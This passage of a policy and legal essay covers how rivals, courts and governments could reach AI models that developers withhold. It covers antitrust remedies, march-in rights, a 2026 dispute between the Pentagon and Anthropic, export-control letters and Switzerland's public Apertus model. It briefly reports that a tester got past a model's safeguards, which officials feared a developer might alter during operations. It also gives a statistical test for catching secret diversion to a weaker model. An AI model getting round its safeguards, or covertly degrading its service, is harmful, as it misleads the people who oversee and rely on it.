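
| Period | Length | Number of seven-month leads |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T: complaint to decree | 84 months | 12 |
| Google: complaint to liability ruling | About 45 months | 6.5 |
| Google: complaint to final judgment | About 61 months | Nearly 9 |
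| Google: complaint to expected end of appeals | 85 to 88 months | About 12 |

The last row uses an estimate, relayed by Entrepreneur in September 2025, that the Google case would end in late 2027 or early 2028. The AT&T case took as long without going to trial. The six months Google has to build privacy safeguards would alone use up most of a seven-month lead.

Judges can order a company to act before a trial, but the plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win. A rival asking for a model that nobody has ever sold would struggle to show that.

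A slow case can still matter for later models. Mehta's order covers the index that Google will use for any future general search product, so Google can't escape the order by renaming the service. A court could likewise order a developer to share each new model for six years, so the order would cover current models even though the first was long out of date. This would help only if the same developer still led when the case ended, and by then it would have had years to use its lead.

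Breaking up the company would take at least as long. US enforcers have recently failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### March-in rights and the Xtandi petition

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets the government order licences without proving an antitrust violation. Under the Act, universities, small businesses and nonprofit organisations can own the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In return, they must report those inventions and try to bring them into use. The government keeps a free licence to use each invention for its own purposes, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *How soon could President Biden enable generic competition to Xtandi* (2023) explains.

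Under section 203 of title 35 of the US Code, the agency that paid for the research can also march in. It can require the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license somebody else on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. It needs one of four grounds:

1. The owner or licensee has not taken effective steps towards "practical application" of the invention, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time.
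2. Health or safety needs are going unmet.
3. Federal rules require the invention to be available for some public use, and it isn't.
4. The owner or licensee has broken the act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

Patients tried to use this power to lower the price of Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug based on inventions from the University of California. Its wholesale price was $160,000 to $180,000 per patient a year, according to Reuters' *US declines to force lower price on cancer drug Xtandi* (2023). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) refused the petition on 21 March 2023, sixteen months after the patients filed it. NIH (2023) reasoned that the drug was widely available, since its maker estimated that more than 200,000 patients had received it by 2021. NIH added that a march-in would involve a "lengthy administrative process" and that the patents had limited time left. It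 had refused several earlier requests, including one about the same drug in 2016.

The petitioners replied that NIH had left out half of the legal test for practical application, which also requires that the public can get an invention's benefits "on reasonable terms". Knowledge Ecology International's *Cancer patients file administrative appeal on NIH rejection of Xtandi march-in petition* accuses the agency of repeatedly ignoring those words. The Biden administration drafted guidance that would let agencies consider price. The American Institute of Physics reported after the Harvard dispute began that the Trump administration had not withdrawn the draft.

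The first ground would give the agency a much stronger argument against a withheld invention than it did against Xtandi, which pharmacies already sold. Suppose a university develops a training method with a federal grant, patents it and licenses it exclusively to an AI developer, which then uses it only for an internal model. The public gets neither the method nor the model. However, a march-in would let a rival use only the method, not the model trained with it. It would also be slow, because under section 203 an order on this ground cannot take effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals.

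### The Commerce Department and Harvard

No agency had ever used march-in rights when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard on 8 August 2025. He accused the university of breaching the legal and contractual terms of its federal research funding (IPWatchdog, *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*, 2025). He said his department would review Harvard's compliance and begin the process of licensing its patents to others. The department also said it would take ownership of inventions that Harvard had failed to report in time, a separate power under section 202 (MBHB, *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*). The patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Higher Ed Dive.

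*The Bayh-Dole Tripwire* (Cummings, 2026) still described the move as a threat in May 2026, more than nine months later. By then the government had been in a wider conflict with Harvard for over a year. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the act, responded to Lutnick's letter by saying that oversight must follow the law and apply evenly. Agencies had refused patients' requests to march in for decades, and the first serious attempt came from a government putting pressure on an institution it was fighting. An access power over AI developers could likewise be used to punish a company that displeased the government.

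### Government use of private patents

A different law, section 1498 of title 28, covers patents whether or not the government paid for the research. If the government, or a contractor it has authorised, uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can sue the government for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The government therefore doesn't need to negotiate or win a case before using the invention, which makes this the fastest of the powers described here.

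Section 1498 is also the least useful to the public, because it covers only use by or for the government. Suppose a federal laboratory wanted to train its own model with a company's patented method. Section 1498 would let the laboratory start at once and pay the company later, but it would not let a rival company use the same method for its own customers. The power would therefore help the government build a model that nobody else had.

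### Why permission is not enough

A patent application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office publishes the description. In return, the owner can stop others from using the invention for a limited time. A compulsory licence requires the owner to let others use it. After 1956, such licences let Bell's competitors use inventions whose descriptions they could already read.

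Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives its owner no right to stop somebody who discovers the same thing independently, so the owner protects its advantage by telling nobody. A developer protects a model's weights and much of its training recipe this way. Permission to use the weights would be useless to a rival without a copy, and section 1498 would not help a federal agency without one either. The order therefore has to make the developer hand over what it has kept secret.

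March-in rights also don't cover most of what a private developer makes. They apply to inventions that are or could be patentable and that someone conceived or first got working under a federal funding agreement. A model that a company trained with its investors' money doesn't qualify, even if the company sells the government an ordinary subscription to it. A company that developed a new training method under a federal research contract might have to license the method, but probably not the weights, which are a file of numbers and not obviously an invention.

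Congress could write a law that covered trade secrets, but the government would probably have to pay for them, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution's rule against taking property without compensation can protect them. The Defense Production Act might already give the government some power over privately funded models, but its purpose is national defence, not helping the developer's rivals.

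Courts have nevertheless ordered companies to share know-how along with patents. In *United States v. National Lead* (1947), a case about titanium pigments, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to give licensees written information about methods and processes for three years, at a reasonable charge. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ordered General Electric to give up its lamp patents and provide blueprints and technical information in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1953). In *Final Judgment*, Judge Shaw approved a 1964 settlement that required H. K. Porter, a maker of electrical materials, to provide know-how to actual or potential manufacturers. Courts can therefore require a company to share secret know-how once they have found a violation or the company has agreed to settle.

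### What a useful order would contain

Suppose the security company from the earlier example has won, and a judge must now give it the benefit of the developer's withheld model. The judge could order one or more of five things.

| Part of the order | What it gives the rival | What a court could check | What would be hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy it can run and modify | Whether the delivered file behaves like the developer's | Theft, misuse and later versions |
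| Interface access | Answers, without a copy | Speed, price, limits and quality | Disguised reductions in quality |
| Training methods | A start on building its own model | Whether the documents arrived | Whether they leave out something essential |
| Staff help | Practical knowledge that nobody wrote down | Hours spent | Whether the staff are really trying |
| Compute | The capacity to run the model at scale | The number of chips reserved | How many the rival should get |

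**Weights** would give the rival the most independence and need the least supervision after delivery. An expert could check the delivered copy by running the same prompts through it and the original under identical settings. But a judge could never undo a mistaken order, since the rival might lose the file to thieves or run the model without safeguards. The judge would also have to specify which version to deliver, because the developer may have a helpful-only version for its staff and a safer one for outsiders.

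**Training methods** have the best legal precedents but would take longest to help, because the rival would have to train its own model, which needs chips, money and months of work. In *National Lead*, the information covered the methods in use on the date of the licence. A rival that got the same terms would receive the methods for a model that the developer was about to replace.

**Staff help** made the transistor symposium valuable, because engineers can explain in a day what a document leaves out. A judge can order engineers to attend but can't make them volunteer their most useful know-how. Bell was not trying to compete in most of its licensees' industries, so its staff had little reason to hold back.

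Interface access with some guaranteed compute is therefore the combination a court could most plausibly supervise. The rival could use the model quickly, and the court could end the arrangement if it went wrong. The court could base much of its order on the one against Google, which covers qualified recipients, security audits, service as fast and reliable as other users get, and a committee that can inspect the source code.

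Three of its terms would need changing:

- Google need not answer "synthetic queries", which come from software and not from people. A security scanner consists almost entirely of such queries, so the order would have to allow them and limit distillation in another way, for example with a daily cap and a ban on training with the answers.
- Google must treat competitors as well as its other customers. With no customers to compare against, the judge would have to use the developer's own staff as the standard.
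- For an AI model, marginal cost would leave out the cost of training and the value of any internal work that the rival's queries displace. A judge who wanted to protect investment would have to add something for both.

A judge would have to specify the share of compute to reserve for the rival. In the earlier illustration, a leading developer ran 46,000 copies of its model for its own purposes, at $10 an hour each. Reserving 1% of that capacity would give the rival 460 copies, at a cost to the rival of about $110,000 a day, or $40 million a year. A small security company might be unable to afford this even at cost. Reserving 20% would take away a fifth of the copies the developer uses for its own work. Counting the copies would be easy, but the judge would have no legal formula for choosing between 1% and 20%.

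The committee could also test whether the developer was secretly sending some of the rival's queries to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with suspected distillation. Suppose it diverts a share *p* of the queries, and an expert can recognise a diverted answer with probability *q*. If the committee sends *n* test prompts through the rival's account, and the developer can't tell them apart from ordinary ones, the chance of catching at least one is

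1 − (1 − *p* × *q*)ⁿ

If the developer diverts 5% of queries and experts recognise one diverted answer in five, 300 prompts give about a 95% chance of catching it. This assumes the experts never mistake an ordinary bad answer for a diverted one. In practice, they would need to send the same prompts through a staff account for comparison and check the developer's logs and code before accusing it.

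New versions of the model would be a bigger problem than cheating. The order would have to require access to any model that the developer's staff had used for, say, 30 days, and make the developer tell the committee when each one came into use. Otherwise the developer could comply by offering only last year's model. For years, the judge would also have to settle disputes about price and safeguards. Biunno mentions that a company seeking Bell's modem patents once asked the court to set its royalties, even though a patent, unlike a model, does not change after the licence is signed.

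If a judge started writing these terms after a five-year lawsuit, they would come too late for the model at issue. A legislature could write the terms, approve qualified recipients and set up a committee in advance, so that access began 30 days after the developer started using a model internally. That would fit within a seven-month lead. Lawmakers would also have to impose a duty to share on companies that had broken no law, and decide beforehand whether the duty still applied when the government wanted the model for itself.

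## Compulsion by the state: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 release controls

Congress has passed no law giving outsiders quick access to withheld models, but the US government already has powers that can, within days, change what a developer supplies. In 2026 it used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic. It first tried to get a model on its own terms, and later cut off public access to two models.

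### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a set of models reserved for national-security work. The terms were looser than Anthropic's commercial ones. They allowed, for example, offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

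These limits were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

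That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

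Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the military must decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier may hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If accurate, this is the strongest support for the complaint about a veto, since a commander might have no time to call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations.

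The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, but Claude was then the only model used for the military's most sensitive work. "We need them and we need them now", a defence official said in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Anthropic's models. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

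The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. He also barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

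Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

In April Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview and later gave government partners access to it. News reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. One part of the government was getting Anthropic's withheld model through cooperation while another was removing the company's ordinary models.

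### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. The suit in California challenged the designation under one law, together with the wider bans by Trump and Hegseth. The suit in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit challenged the designation under the other law.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into models it had delivered. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that criticised it publicly. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. She added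 that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

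On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

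Both cases concern a government that refuses to buy from a company. They do not resolve whether it can force a company to sell, as Hegseth also threatened to do.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed that threat the day after the ultimatum, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He finds good arguments on both sides, though he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. He explains that the Act gives the president several powers that differ greatly in strength.

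**Priority orders** require a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's. Agencies regularly use them to buy ordinary goods, including software. Even these orders can reduce public access when chips are scarce. The leading developer in the earlier illustration could run about 460,000 copies of its model if it used all its computing power to run them. If the government ordered 100,000 of those copies, everyone else would have over a fifth fewer.

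**Compelled contracts and allocation** go further. The president can make a company accept a contract it is able to perform, and can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. Former military appeals judge James Baker has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since then, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

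In principle, allocation could help outsiders. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could try to make a developer supply its withheld security model to hospitals or power companies. However, the president would choose the recipients. Before using this power to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

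**Information gathering** under section 705 is the power most clearly suited to a model that outsiders don't know about. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used it to require reports from developers of the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reports had to cover training activities, safety test results, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. The duty began with training, so it applied even to a model that its developer never meant to sell. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

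Reports under section 705 go to the executive, and the Act generally keeps them confidential if the company asks. The government could therefore learn that a withheld model exists without competitors, voters or customers finding out.

### An existing model, a changed one and a new one

According to Rozenshtein, what Hegseth could have demanded under the Act depends on whether it lets the government require products that a company doesn't already make. Some agencies have said it does. Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it hasn't. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that claim very broad powers from ambiguous laws.

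The Pentagon would have had a strong claim if it had wanted only the Claude that other customers buy, on the usual terms. It more likely wanted the same weights without the two contractual limits. The government could describe this as an existing product on new terms and rely on the president's power to set conditions when he allocates services. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here, though neither side would be sure of winning.

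A demand to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would look much more like an order for a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But in 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, partly because Congress had not granted that power. The government has a stronger legal basis under the Act than it had against Apple, because the Act expressly authorises some compulsion.

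A model that its developer has never sold falls between these demands. The developer wouldn't have to build anything new, but the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. OpenAI could use that argument for a mathematics model that only its staff can query. Anthropic would find it harder to use for Mythos Preview, because it has supplied that model to the Glasswing partners. As in refusal-to-deal law, a developer has a stronger legal defence if it hasn't shared the model with anyone.

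A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it, because wilful disobedience is a crime. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes act on such requests within days. He adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat didn't, but other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

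### Speech, property and the Act's expiry

Forced retraining could violate the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech if a developer's choices about how its model answers count as editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions by social media platforms about what to show are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. Lin's ruling doesn't settle these questions either, because it concerned punishment for what Anthropic's executives said in public.

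The speech objection is weakest against an order to hand over a withheld model unchanged, since the developer would not have to express anything new. A property objection is more natural in that case, because the constitutional rule against taking property without compensation can cover trade secrets. But the usual remedy is money, so the government could keep the model even if the developer won its claim.

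Customers who lose access to a model because the government requisitions it may not be compensated. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output of that steel during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A bank that lost its place in the queue for a model would face the same difficulty in getting compensation.

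The Act's main powers are temporary, and Congress has extended them many times. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the latest extension ran to September 2026. The administration was still using the Act in October to fund increased fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, but that doesn't establish that Congress renewed the power to compel contracts. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence until the Act became a general tool of economic intervention. If so, the government could later use even a renewal meant for factories as authority over AI.

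### Voluntary access before release

Mythos also prompted a broader policy. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a framework for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and helps to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

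Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, objects to giving the NSA this role. CAISI, a civilian office, had been testing models under publicly announced agreements since 2024 and had completed more than 40 assessments. The order gave the decisive judgement to an intelligence agency instead. She accepts that test questions must stay secret, but complains that the standard itself is secret and that companies have no guaranteed way to challenge a decision.

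The timing matters more for a withheld model, because the 30 days come before a developer shares a model with its partners, and a model that stays inside the company may never reach that stage. A developer can ask about a model still in development, and Tillipman notes that the NSA director doesn't have to wait for a request. But the director can't assess a model without knowing that it exists.

### The order of 12 June

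On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July.

The government did not publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was probably export-control law, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

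Weights fit these export rules best because they are the technology itself, but people who use Claude through an interface never receive them. The government could argue that a model's answers are controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. It is much less clear that using a model remotely is an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

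The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, which gives some reason to suspect a vendetta but doesn't establish how serious the flaw was.

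The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, making it the only measure in these disputes that directly limited internal deployment. But American staff could still use the models, so the order turned two products into withheld models for 19 days.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. Instead, on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still off the market, it released a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public waited only about two weeks, but the government had influenced who got access first and when everyone else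 could get it.

Two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration then took a larger part in choosing the early users (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had previously chosen its own through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after their release and relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to give details.

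### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs the state's permission before it acts, and the state can punish it for acting without it. The June order created no such system. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as a sign that the administration had little appetite for regulating AI. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system because the order relied on no statute that could support one.

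Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reached the opposite conclusion after the events of June and July. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication *Lawfare*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the government's request as optional. He also notes that the public still can't tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

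Tillipman explains how the pressure could continue without another export-control letter. An agency can give bidders extra credit for taking part in the framework, and later make participation a condition of the contract. Contractors can then pass that condition on to their suppliers, including an AI developer that never signed a federal contract. The government's programme for approving cloud services began as guidance, became in practice a requirement for selling to agencies, and was later written into law.

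The events of June and July support Conner's view for developers that want federal business or fear export controls. They don't show that the administration could stop a determined company for long, since OpenAI chose to comply and Anthropic got its models back before any court had ruled. Unlike a formal licence, the secret framework gives a company no published standard and no decision to appeal, so it is harder to challenge and easier for officials to apply unequally. Conner worries that the administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

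### Who gets a model that the state compels

The US government has not yet used a legal order to obtain a model that its developer was withholding. Claude was already on sale when Hegseth made his threat, and Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview willingly. But officials could use section 705 to discover a withheld model, and the allocation power might let them require the developer to supply it. These powers can also work within days or weeks, before a seven-month lead ends.

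None of them requires the government to share what it obtains. If it forced OpenAI to supply its mathematics model to the NSA, OpenAI would no longer be the model's only user, but competitors and the public would still have no access. The administration could also restrict the model's release, so that only the company's staff and the state could use it. For anyone who worries about exclusive access, this could be worse than leaving the model with the company, because a government also has police, armed forces and the power to classify information.

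Hegseth's supporters can reply that elected officials are more accountable than a company's executives. Amodei wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, provided there were protections against political favouritism. Accountability is a good argument for a public power to stop dangerous releases, but a weaker argument for secret access on whatever terms the executive branch chooses, because voters can't judge a use they don't know about. Anthropic's two limits were among the few outside restraints on how the Pentagon used its model, and the Pentagon tried to remove them.

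### What courts, Congress and allies could do

Courts can move much faster here than in an antitrust case. By June a court had temporarily blocked the California designation and the government-wide ban, and Lin gave her full ruling six months after Trump's order. But judges usually defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute that courts normally use to review agency actions, so a company can mainly argue only that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

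A more basic limit is that courts act only when somebody sues. Anthropic sued because the government was hurting its business. A developer that willingly gives the state exclusive use of a model has no reason to sue, and outsiders may never learn of the arrangement. Even when a developer wins, the court protects its right to refuse the government but doesn't give anyone else access to the model.

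Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, so that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons don't depend on one supplier's contract. He also thinks any power to switch models off needs clear standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the restriction. Members of Congress have introduced two early bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

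Those proposals mostly concern models that a company wants to release. To limit exclusive state use, Congress would also need to know which unreleased models agencies are using and for what. It could require agencies to report this use to its intelligence committees, have independent evaluators with security clearances test the models, and make each exclusive arrangement expire unless officials justify renewing it. Congress would then know about the arrangements, though the public might still learn little. A president who opposed such a bill could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override the veto.

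Allied governments have much less influence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the June order lets the US government see new models before anyone else. The wording Anthropic quoted from the 12 June letter made no exception for allies, so a similar order could shut out Britain's AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in April. An ally can require tests before a company sells a model in its market, but that requirement wouldn't cover a model the company doesn't sell. It can also negotiate with Washington for early access, but that would need American consent, as Britain's briefing on the cryptographic weaknesses did.

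## Public compute: the Swiss Apertus model and national programmes

Instead of taking a strong model from a company, a government can buy chips and let public researchers build or test models on them. Public compute is computing power that a public body owns or pays for and lends out, usually for free. Its supporters hope for independent research, a public alternative to commercial models and outside checks on what companies claim. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) points out that many researchers and educators lack the tools to investigate fundamental questions about AI. Switzerland has gone further than most countries by training a large language model on a public machine and publishing everything about it.

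### How Switzerland built Apertus

The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger of the model's two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. The team left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their pages, and removed those sites from older copies of the web too. It also used a training method that skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, which makes it hard for the model to memorise a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found almost no word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

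Apertus was trained on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors, using up to 4,096 of them at once. The main run took about 6 million processor hours, not counting failures and downtime. Renting that much time at an assumed $2 per processor hour would cost $12 million. The run used about 6% of the hours Alps could supply in a year, enough to give 600 research groups 10,000 hours each. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, this and related Swiss models took over 10 million hours in total.

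The Apertus team published the weights, the training code, the scripts that prepare the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Most companies that release open-weight models publish far less, so outsiders can use those models but can't find out what data they were trained on. A researcher who doubts the result on memorisation in Apertus can check the training text and repeat the test.

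### How well Apertus performs

The table gives percentage scores from the team's own tests. OLMo 2 is another fully published model, from an American nonprofit. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are open-weight models released in 2024.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Common sense in several languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
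| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Writing short programs | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus did best where its designers had concentrated, on languages other than English. It was far behind in mathematics and programming, partly because the team had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as most of the other developers had. Those are also the skills that matter most for AI research and hacking. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

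Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It reasons better and can understand images and audio. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it on 20 questions and scored how well the supplied sources supported its answers. Apertus 1.5 scored 0.61, hardly more than the first version, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.80. The test was very small, but Liip had already decided that Apertus was not ready for its clients.

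Apertus is more useful as a public service than these scores suggest. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Ibrahim reports four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

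### How far Apertus is from the frontier

Researchers estimate the computing that went into a model from its size and its training data:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

In *C* ≈ 6*ND*, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Apertus, 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The team's more detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴.

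Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company released in July 2025, but calls both figures speculative. It gives no figures for the leading closed models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The size of data centres gives some idea of what was possible. In May 2026 the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI had observed was Meta's Prometheus, with computing power equal to about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The last column below shows how long Alps would need if all its processors, each counted as one H100, worked as efficiently as they did on Apertus.

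| Training run | Operations | Relative to Apertus | Time on all of Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 23 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 | 20 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 7.5 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 74 | 4.7 years |
| 90 days on all of Prometheus | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 270 | 17 years |

The last row gives a site's capacity, not an estimate for any real model, since companies usually divide a site between many jobs. Prometheus also no longer ranks first. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November, at about 1,037 megawatts. All of Alps's processors together would draw about 6 megawatts at the power use that the Apertus team assumed.

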